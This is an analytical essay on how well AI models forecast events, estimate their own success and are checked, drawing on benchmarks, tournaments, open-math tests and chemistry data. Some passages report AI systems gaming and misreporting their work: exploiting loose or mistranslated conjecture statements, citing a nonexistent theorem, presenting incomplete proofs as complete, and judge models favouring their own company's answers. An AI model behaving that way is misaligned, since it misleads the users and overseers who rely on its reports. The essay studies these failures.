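The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which puts 500 yes-or-no questions to language models every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes how it works. Software generates half of the questions from regularly updated data, for example whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

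The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer models have answered different ones. Comparing Brier scores directly would favour whoever had the easier questions, so FRI subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For market questions, this estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03 (lower is better). On a harder question, where the price is 50% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.25. A forecaster who said 60% has a squared error of 0.16 but an adjusted score of −0.09, because this forecast improved more on the market.

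The data questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty and the forecasters' skill together from all the forecasters' results. The superforecasters and the newest models answered no questions in common, so they can be compared only through older models that answered some questions from each set.

### Level with the best human forecasters

In October 2025, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.081 and that of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was 0.101. These figures have the average difficulty added back. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to catch up in November 2026, give or take a year. Already in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system,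 from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore don't rule out equal skill, though they don't establish it. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters.

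In each season of FutureEval, a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, which is no evidence of a real difference. Metaculus scores the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome 60.2% instead of 60%. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, which is like 60% against 49%, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

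Single bots are still weaker than the best individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring. The leading bots are also built specifically for forecasting. In a separate Metaculus competition in spring 2026, a simple bot combining Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search finished 33rd of 1,130, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions.

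### An old baseline and many entries

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to FRI's claim within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and updating them little, while the AI systems have kept improving. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams outperformed individuals in earlier trials. FRI acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

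Another problem is that if enough systems take the test every two weeks, one will eventually pass by chance, as a respondent noted in an FRI survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. FRI partly guards against this by waiting 50 days before ranking a system, which gives the system a longer record.

Neither objection applies to FutureEval. The professionals forecast the same questions as the bots, at the same time. Metaculus chooses the bot team by its results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so lucky results on those questions don't count in the comparison. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The two teams' close scores are therefore better evidence of parity than the ForecastBench ranking, though the sample is small. The teams shared 99 questions in the spring, and the 95% confidence interval ran from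 a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

### Copying the market price

On the main ForecastBench leaderboard, models see a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the price it had been shown. Bastani and colleagues reported this and said that copying the market price reveals little about a model's ability.

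*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by copying every market price. ForecastBench now reports its results on a Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. In August 2026, copying would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying. When FRI ran its own models, they typically scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, so copying the prices would have scored higher.

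Dominus then compared 527 entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave these two p-values uncorrected because other people had already singled out both entries. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but FRI had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, on much of the same data, so its p-value should be corrected somewhat for selection.

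Ordinary models add even less information beyond the market price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that the amount they add is close to zero and hasn't increased as models have grown. In the one round with human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

Matching the market is a greater achievement for a model that hasn't seen the market price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares models with the market price at the moment their information ends. On the Brier Index, six models that could search scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it. Without search, every model scored below the market, by up to 10.8 points. Search may give a model the news that traders have, but it may also reveal the market price. The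 *Financial Times* found that an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment notes that the system, in explaining one forecast, reported relying heavily on market-based trackers.

Copying market prices affects a model's calibration as well as its skill. If the prices are well calibrated, a model that repeats them is too, but it would lose that calibration on questions that have no market, such as whether an untested compound will work.

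### What the scores reveal about calibration

Matching the market's Brier score doesn't prove that a system is well calibrated. But a badly calibrated system could match it only by being much better than the market at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which is unlikely. The leading systems are therefore probably fairly well calibrated on these questions.

Results from an earlier test look much worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) describes KalshiBench, a test that gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The models had no search tools. The published ECEs run from 0.120 to 0.395, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%.

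| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 |

The higher ECEs are hard to reconcile with the other columns. GPT-5.2's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, not 40. The prompt probably caused the discrepancy. The model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". After answering "no", it could easily have misread this as confidence in its own answer. Nel's accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times, but it gave a number below 50% only once. An answer of "no" with a confidence of 95 therefore almost certainly meant 95% confidence in "no", but the scoring treated it as a 95% chance of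 "yes".

If GPT-5.2's numbers are instead read as confidence in its own answers, Nel's error rates imply an ECE of about 0.15 and a Brier score of about 0.25, close to the 0.24 from always giving the base rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B also gave far fewer numbers below 50% than they gave "no" answers, so their scores are suspect too. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse rests mainly on GPT-5.2's results, so it is unreliable. The models were still overconfident, since they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time when they were more than 90% sure of an answer.

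KalshiBench also differed from the 2026 tournaments in that its models were older, worked from memory and gave one forecast each. The comparison with and without search, described above, suggests that search accounts for much of the improvement. Averaging forecasts from several bots also helps. In the spring FutureEval season, the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Adding weak bots undoes the gain, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.

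Developers can also recalibrate a system's forecasts using questions that have already been settled. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a separate model trained to do this. Tournaments supply thousands of settled questions, the kind of feedback that calibration guarantees require.

### From public events to new scientific claims

Most of these questions have a known base rate, and FutureEval's standard prompt includes a reminder to favour the status quo because the world changes slowly. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled. Good Judgment adds that some so-called market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really questions about data. It says its clients ask about newer situations with less evidence.

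Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers how well the models' success will carry over to less traditional questions, such as conditional questions about how crime would change if a city cut police funding. Questions about untested hypotheses are similar, since they are about what would happen if someone ran the experiment. When FRI tested models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

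The other kind is about AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One such event is weak evidence of poor calibration, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But we would expect a long run of errors in the same direction if forecasters used a base rate from the past that no longer held.

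Good results on public events show that models can be calibrated about outcomes that nobody knows yet, at least with search, averaging and a good record of similar cases. They are much weaker evidence that models are calibrated about new scientific claims. Election records include the losers, so a model can forecast elections well without correcting for missing failures. The record for a new kind of drug may be sparse and leave out failures.

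### Questions with no available answer

A good forecaster should recognise questions that have no right answer. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For 162 of them, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", because the question was malformed or about an organ that doesn't exist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose it for 14 of the 162 (8.6%). Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, chose it for 17 (10.5%).

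The unanswerable questions account for most of GPT-6 Sol's miscalibration. Its average confidence was 97.3% and its overall accuracy was 82.7%, for an ECE of 0.146. It made 148 of its 237 errors on the 162 unanswerable questions. On the 1,096 questions with an ordinary right answer, it was correct 94.6% of the time, so even with 100% confidence it would have been overconfident by only 5.4 points on average. A test with only answerable questions would have made it look fairly well calibrated.

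The models had no warning that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research with the same questions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered "I don't know" 3.7% of the time without a warning and 44% to 52% of the time with one. The questions about a fictional organ are also an imperfect test, because "None of the above" was another option and is a defensible answer. Jev chose it for 38 of those 100 questions but picked a specific medical answer for 52.

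Unlike these defective questions, a question about a future share price is clear but almost impossible to answer better than chance. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The effect was about the same in a related experiment that replaced every number in the panel with figures from another date.

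A short instruction to decide first whether the question was knowable cut the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%. The models could therefore recognise unpredictable questions but often didn't check for them before answering. They also understood the panels, answering questions about what such panels showed with 99.9% accuracy in a separate experiment. Individual models differed widely from the averages. In the experiment with altered panels, four never gave a probability and three nearly always did.

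However, Aggarwal counts any probability as a failure, including 50%, which is the calibrated answer for a coin flip. Most of the answers were close to 50%. If only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% count, the failure rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. ForecastBench also has questions based on share prices, for which a forecast near 50% is a good one. Aggarwal's experiment is therefore better evidence that models fail to label unpredictable questions as such than that they are overconfident about them.

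The probabilities scored badly, with a Brier score of 0.281 and an AUROC of 0.346, which means that events that happened usually got lower probabilities than events that didn't. The models tended to predict that recent price trends would continue, and in these cases those trends didn't continue, so the poor scores probably reflect the period tested. If share prices are unpredictable, an AUROC so far below 0.5 can't last, because anyone could make money by betting against the models.

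### Checking probabilities without an answer key

Consistency checks, like the earlier one on a football team's chances, also work when nobody knows the answer. The simplest checks that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 70% to "the drug works" and 60% to "the drug doesn't work". Someone who treated these as fair prices for bets that pay $1 if correct would spend $1.30 on the pair and get back $1, whether or not the drug worked.

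Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such checks on Jev and on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of 160 short texts had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, the models gave the probability that it applied and, in a separate request, the probability that it didn't. These should add up to 1, but Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated answers would explain. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it stated the probabilities as numbers and by 0.293 when the researchers used its token probabilities. With token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

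If a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation consistently add up to more than 1, or consistently to less, the average error sets a minimum on its miscalibration, even when nobody knows which claims are true. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so the share of true statements and the share of true negations must add up to 1. Qwen's token probabilities for the two added up to 0.736 on average, which is 0.264 too low. The gaps between its average probability and the share of true claims, one for statements and one for negations, must therefore total at least 0.264. ECE can't be smaller than the gap for the same claims, so Qwen's ECE averaged over statements and negations is at least 0.13. For Jev, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.03.

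Errors in both directions prove less about calibration. If half of the pairs add up to 1.2 and the other half to 0.8, the errors can cancel, so the model could still be calibrated on each kind of claim. But a user asking about one of those pairs would get a different answer depending on how they phrased the question.

A forecaster who knows nothing can easily pass the checks. Forecaster C, who gave every hypothesis a 70% chance when only 20% were true, would pass if they also gave every negation 30%. A model can also pass by being certain, because 100% and 0% add up to 100% whichever claim is true. A developer could make any model pass this check by asking only for the first probability and subtracting it from 1 to get the second.

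The checks reveal more when the probabilities must add up to a known total. If exactly one of ten genes causes a disease and a model gives each gene a 30% chance, its probabilities add up to 300% and are three times too high on average. But if ten untested drugs are unrelated, any number of them could work. A model that gives each drug a 30% chance breaks no rule of probability, even if none of them works.

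## Tests on open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a tester can often settle an open question with a proof, without waiting for an event or running an experiment. AI systems now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove. In late 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They posted the proof in Lean, software that checks every step by fixed rules, and it passed in under 48 hours, according to the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

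Models can therefore find right answers beyond what humans already know. To be calibrated, they would also have to estimate accurately, before attempting a problem, how likely they are to find an answer and, afterwards, how likely that answer is to be right.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) collects sequences of whole numbers and conjectures about them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini choose 500 open conjectures from the OEIS and translate them into Lean. They asked for conjectures that were interesting and suited to automated proof, but not famous. Eight were excluded for technical reasons, and the team's system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved 44 of the other 492 (9%).

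In August 2026 Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models with a few simple tools. A model could resolve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%) with a spending limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200. One model proved a 2019 conjecture for about $5, showing that 43 is the largest number with at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to the number itself. Another model refuted a 2013 conjecture with a counterexample at 550,172.

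Many of these conjectures were probably open because few people had tried them. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. A few were also easier in Lean than on paper. One conjecture was that a sequence matched another in a published figure, but the Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so a model could prove it in one step. A stricter checking program rejected Claude Opus 4.8's answers to five conjectures that had been mistranslated in a different way. It also accepted two proofs that the first checker had lacked the resources to finish checking, so the total fell only from 147 to 144.

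In one version of the test, the models could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but this didn't raise their scores. With 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The models may still be limited by the text available to them, since they had probably read most of those papers in training and obscure conjectures may have little relevant literature anyway. The archive also consisted of finished papers, which leave out most failed attempts, so the test can't show whether a record of failures would help. On these problems, more computation helped the models more than access to the archive did, raising the share of conjectures resolved by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

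Answers in mathematics follow from axioms, so a model can make progress on an open problem by reasoning, without new experiments. Tests on these problems therefore give little evidence of how far reasoning can replace missing experiments in other fields, for example on an untested drug.

### A model's forecasts of its own success

The study by Khaitan and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a model can predict which open problems it can solve. It covers geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures, half obscure and half moderately well known, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. It then worked on them until 1 September, using web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself.

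Khaitan and colleagues left 13 problems out of the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions, and two had a missing condition that the model exploited. If the forecasts for the remaining 87 had been calibrated, the model would have solved about 54 of them, but it solved nine.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
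|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

The forecasts were too high in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 equals the gap between the average forecast and the share of problems solved. Ranking problems by forecast still had some practical value, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, while 17 problems picked at random would have included about two of the nine it solved overall.

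The model's usual mistake was to treat a reduction as a proof. It would show that a conjecture followed from a simpler statement but fail to prove that statement. Its attempt at the one problem it put at 90% failed this way, because it couldn't prove a set of inequalities.

The overconfidence is beyond serious doubt, because even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, 18.5%, is far below 61.7%. The evidence of discrimination is much weaker, because several of the problems were linked. One argument solved two of the nine and another solved three, so there were only six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

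Unequal effort could also have produced some of the ranking. The study had no fixed budget per problem and doesn't report how many attempts each one received. If more effort went to the problems the model rated most promising, it would have solved more of them for that reason alone. A bigger budget might have raised the success rate, but if spending had the same effect here as on OEIS Open, a hundredfold increase would have added only about 20 percentage points.

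All the forecasts were at 50% or above, so the study can't show whether this model's forecasts of 10% are calibrated. It also tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones.

### Choosing problems by one's own forecasts

The model chose the problems because its forecasts for them were high. A calibrated forecaster would still have been calibrated on problems chosen this way. If it succeeds on 60% of all the problems it rates at 60%, it will also succeed on 60% of those it chooses, as long as it chooses them only by forecast.

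A forecaster whose estimates are noisy does badly under the same rule. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, but its errors are random, and it gives 60% to 100 problems and about 4.4% to the other 900. Its average forecast is 10%, which is correct. But a list of the problems it rates above 50% contains only the 100 it overrated, and it will solve about ten of them. A calibrated forecaster that couldn't tell the problems apart would have given each one 10% and returned an empty list.

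Noise of this kind could produce an average forecast of about 60% and a success rate of about 10%, so Khaitan and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the model is too optimistic about open problems in general. The gap would still be a failure of calibration, because a forecaster should allow for noise in its own estimates. It would also mislead any mathematician who asked the model for promising problems.

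Asking for exactly 100 problems may have worsened the results. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts were between 50% and 59%, just above the entry requirement, as we would expect if the model had run out of good candidates and padded the list. A better test would ask for forecasts on problems somebody else had drawn at random, and would keep the low forecasts as well as the high ones.

### A random sample of conjectures

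Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew a sample of this kind in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, but they didn't ask the solving models for forecasts. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used models to filter out those already settled, and took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained unresolved after that. The median attempt cost under $2.

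The three models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Each model's answers then went to a new copy of that model for review, and 84% of the answers passed. No expert checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the rate at which the models solve open problems.

Several findings support the warning. In some answers, the models exploited loose wording. For example, they offered the trivial group (a group with only one element) and a graph with a single vertex as counterexamples, cases that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude. The prompt had told the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that somebody had already settled in a later preprint. The reviewing models judged that about 60% of the counterexamples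 from the first two rounds would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try.

People therefore haven't always tried hard to settle a published conjecture, and it may be false as written. If all 125 answers were right about the literal statements, 55 of the 200 conjectures would be true, 70 would be false and 75 would remain open. By Manski's method, the share of true conjectures would lie between 28% and 65%. A model that gave every published conjecture a 90% chance of being true would be badly miscalibrated on the literal statements. The settled conjectures also don't represent the rest well, because easy counterexamples are found early. In the third round, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6.

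Jenne and colleagues also looked for signs that an unfinished attempt was close to success. The failed attempts contained many lemmas and looked nearly complete, but neither their length nor the number of claims they proved predicted whether the next model would complete the proof. Feasibility scores that another model had given the conjectures beforehand were slightly better predictors. They averaged 0.34 for conjectures that were eventually proved and 0.26 for those that stayed open, with a lot of overlap.

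### Successes without failures

Most people learn what AI can do in mathematics from announcements. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." If one company tried 40 problems and another tried 2,000, and each announced 20 solutions, their success rates would be 50% and 1%, but their announcements would look the same.

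Announcing only successes is a more extreme version of publication bias in science. If a company announces no failures, there are none to weight more heavily, so weighting can't correct the bias. An outsider needs to know how many problems the company tried.

The number of attempts per problem matters too. If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Someone who hears only that it solved the problem could easily expect it to solve a similar one on the first try.

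OpenAI's release of 372 mathematics preprints in October 2026 shows how much a reported success rate can depend on the denominator. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a preprint. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. Four days after the release, 42% of the preprints had a complete proof in Lean, the company had withdrawn three, and 14 others had needed repairs.

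Even when the number of problems attempted is known, success rates vary greatly with the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four systems resolved none.

| Problems | How chosen | Check | Resolved |
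|---|---|---|---|
| Integer sequences (Adamczewski) | By a model, as suited to automated proof | Lean | 147 of 492 (30%) |
| Geometric analysis (Khaitan and colleagues) | By the solver, as at least 50% likely | Lean | 9 of 87 (10%) |
| Erdős problems (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | From those still open | Lean | 9 of 353 (3%) |
| Erdős problems (Adamczewski and Bloom) | By an expert, for interest and difficulty | Lean | 2 of 68 (3%) |
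| OpenAI's October release (Leech and colleagues) | By OpenAI | Lean for 42% | 372 of about 4,000 (9%), some partly |
| Recent conjectures (Jenne and colleagues) | At random | The same model | 125 of 200 (63%) proposed |

The systems and budgets also differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It does show that no single probability of AI solving an open problem applies to all the groups, so a forecasting model has to work out which group a new problem resembles. Its training text will be of limited help, because it will contain the 372 preprints and probably very little about the other 3,600 or so problems.

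### When models judge models

Most research questions have no statement in Lean, so testers often ask other models to judge the answers. Nie and colleagues tested this method on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test with a hidden answer key, before applying it to the 500 unsolved questions in UQ. Models tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same company.

A stricter procedure, in which OpenAI's o3 checked each answer repeatedly from several angles, removed most of this bias. It passed 34% of the right answers and, as the published rates imply, about 11% of the wrong ones. Because only about 13% of all the answers were right, just 31% of those that passed were right. The best combination of models reached 40%.

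The o3 procedure passed answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. People were able to check 91 of these answers and accepted 10, or 11%. The drop from 31% to 11% could occur even if o3 judged unsolved questions just as well. The same pass rates for right and wrong answers would produce it if only about 4% of the answers were right. A checker that works tolerably on exam questions will therefore pass mostly wrong answers on unsolved ones, because fewer of the answers it checks are right. These models date from 2025, but the arithmetic applies to any checker that passes some wrong answers.

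*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used four newer models as judges. Seven models each tried 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. On average, the judges credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 14.0% of them, about twice the rate of the next best model. But one judge credited it with 15 solutions and two others with only nine, and all four agreed on eight.

The published counts also show a pattern by company. Two of the seven solvers and one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from OpenAI.

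| Judge | Called solved, of 164 OpenAI answers | Called solved, of 410 other answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

Of all the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers from OpenAI's models the most generously and answers from other developers' models by far the most strictly. This could be the bias that Nie and colleagues found. GPT-5.6 Sol may also be better at mathematics than the other judges, and may have caught errors they missed or followed arguments they couldn't. No experts have reviewed the answers, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

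The judges also noted when an answer claimed more than its argument supported. The share of such answers was at most 10% for GPT-6 Astra, 40% to 73% for Kimi K3, and 30% to 93% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, depending on the judge. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the problems, so it must usually have described its work as incomplete.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra behaved similarly on the problems in geometric analysis. In August it gave itself at least even odds of solving every one, but by September it had claimed no solution for most of them. A model may find it much easier to recognise a gap in a finished attempt than to forecast whether it will find a proof. Its reports on work it has done may therefore deserve more trust than its estimates of what it could do.

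### Proofs graded by experts

Expert referees check informal proofs better than other models do. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so a few people know the answers but no training text contains them. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 referees graded 39 solutions from four systems to ten such problems, without knowing which system had produced each one. The organisers had screened the problems beforehand, and several leading models had failed on all of them.

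At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, meaning they needed at most minor corrections. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls this threshold "somewhat murky" because some solutions were borderline.

The 22 failures are more informative about calibration. In at least four, the system's output made clear that the proof was only partial. In others, a false proof was presented as complete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used without the extra software that the other three teams had built, passed five problems and failed five. In one failure, it cited a paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. In another, it presented its proof as complete but misquoted a known result at the key step, an error that the referees thought a non-expert would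 struggle to find.

The referees often saw solutions that gave the routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments". A reader who judged such a proof by its general care would be most confident in the wrong parts of it. Experts can misjudge these proofs too. In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems in the project's first batch and thought that its solution to the second was probably correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company wrote that it now believed this solution was wrong. It also disclosed that people had chosen the best of several attempts for some problems.

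The instructions may explain some of the false claims. In its prompt for the second batch, OpenAI told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof, and the referees' summaries don't mention the model admitting a gap in any of its five failures. Jenne and colleagues instead told GPT-5.6 Sol in their first prompt that a proof with a gap was far worse than an honest "unresolved", and the model left 118 of the 200 conjectures unresolved. The models and problems were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

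First Proof (2026) reported in October that it had changed the scoring for its third batch. Referees could now give negative scores, so a system did better to return nothing than to return a wrong proof. This resembles the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Despite the penalty, the one system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, submitted only solutions with major errors.

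## Experiments that change the training data or the training reward

First Proof penalised wrong proofs from models that had already finished training. Developers can also train a model on different data, or reward different behaviour during training, and compare it with a model trained in the usual way. These comparisons can separate causes that tests on finished models do not.

### Learning from failed reactions

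Chemists have run the clearest experiments on training data, using small statistical models that learn from tables of reactions instead of prose. Chemistry papers mostly report reactions that worked. A model trained only on these reactions can fit its data perfectly by predicting success every time. *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* (2021) describes a similar problem in programs that predict the products of a reaction. If the data contain no mixtures that failed to react, the programs tend to predict a chemical change, although many mixtures do not react.

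Even the recorded successes may be unusually good. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* reports that yields of this widely used reaction skew high in both patents and papers, possibly because chemists went on to improve the reactions that gave low yields.

Laboratory notebooks record failed experiments as well as successful ones. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes a model that Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained in 2016 on nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them failures, from a decade of work in one laboratory. The reactions were attempts to make crystals from vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. When the team tried organic ingredients that the laboratory hadn't tested before, the reactions recommended by the model worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced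 chemists, according to ChemistryViews. The model did as well with ingredients unlike those in its training data as with similar ones.

This comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the model was compared with a group of chemists, not with the same model trained only on successes. The 89% is also a success rate for reactions the model had picked, so it is evidence of discrimination, not calibration. *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025) mentions a project that looked at failures more directly, using a robot to reconstruct some failed attempts to make a metal-organic framework, a type of porous crystal. With the failures added to the data, the researchers found the best conditions yet reported for making it.

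### Experiments that nobody chose

Even a notebook that records every failure contains only the experiments someone chose to run. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested whether those choices matter. They studied crystals made from metal oxides and amines, a family of organic molecules. A public database held 5,010 such structures made with 415 amines, but 70 of those amines appeared in 79% of the structures.

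To test whether popular amines work better, the team ran 548 reactions with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and the quantities at random within physically sensible limits. In about ten attempts each, 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones (75%) gave at least one good crystal. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that chemists had settled on the better amines. The chemists had also run almost every reaction in three years of notebooks at a pH of 8, while the random reactions succeeded over a wide range.

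Jia and colleagues then trained models on either 467 reactions from the notebooks or 370 random ones. Both sets included failures and covered the same 37 amines, so they differed mainly in whether people chose the conditions or they were selected at random. On 110 new reactions with 11 other amines, the model trained on random reactions had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the model trained on notebook reactions.

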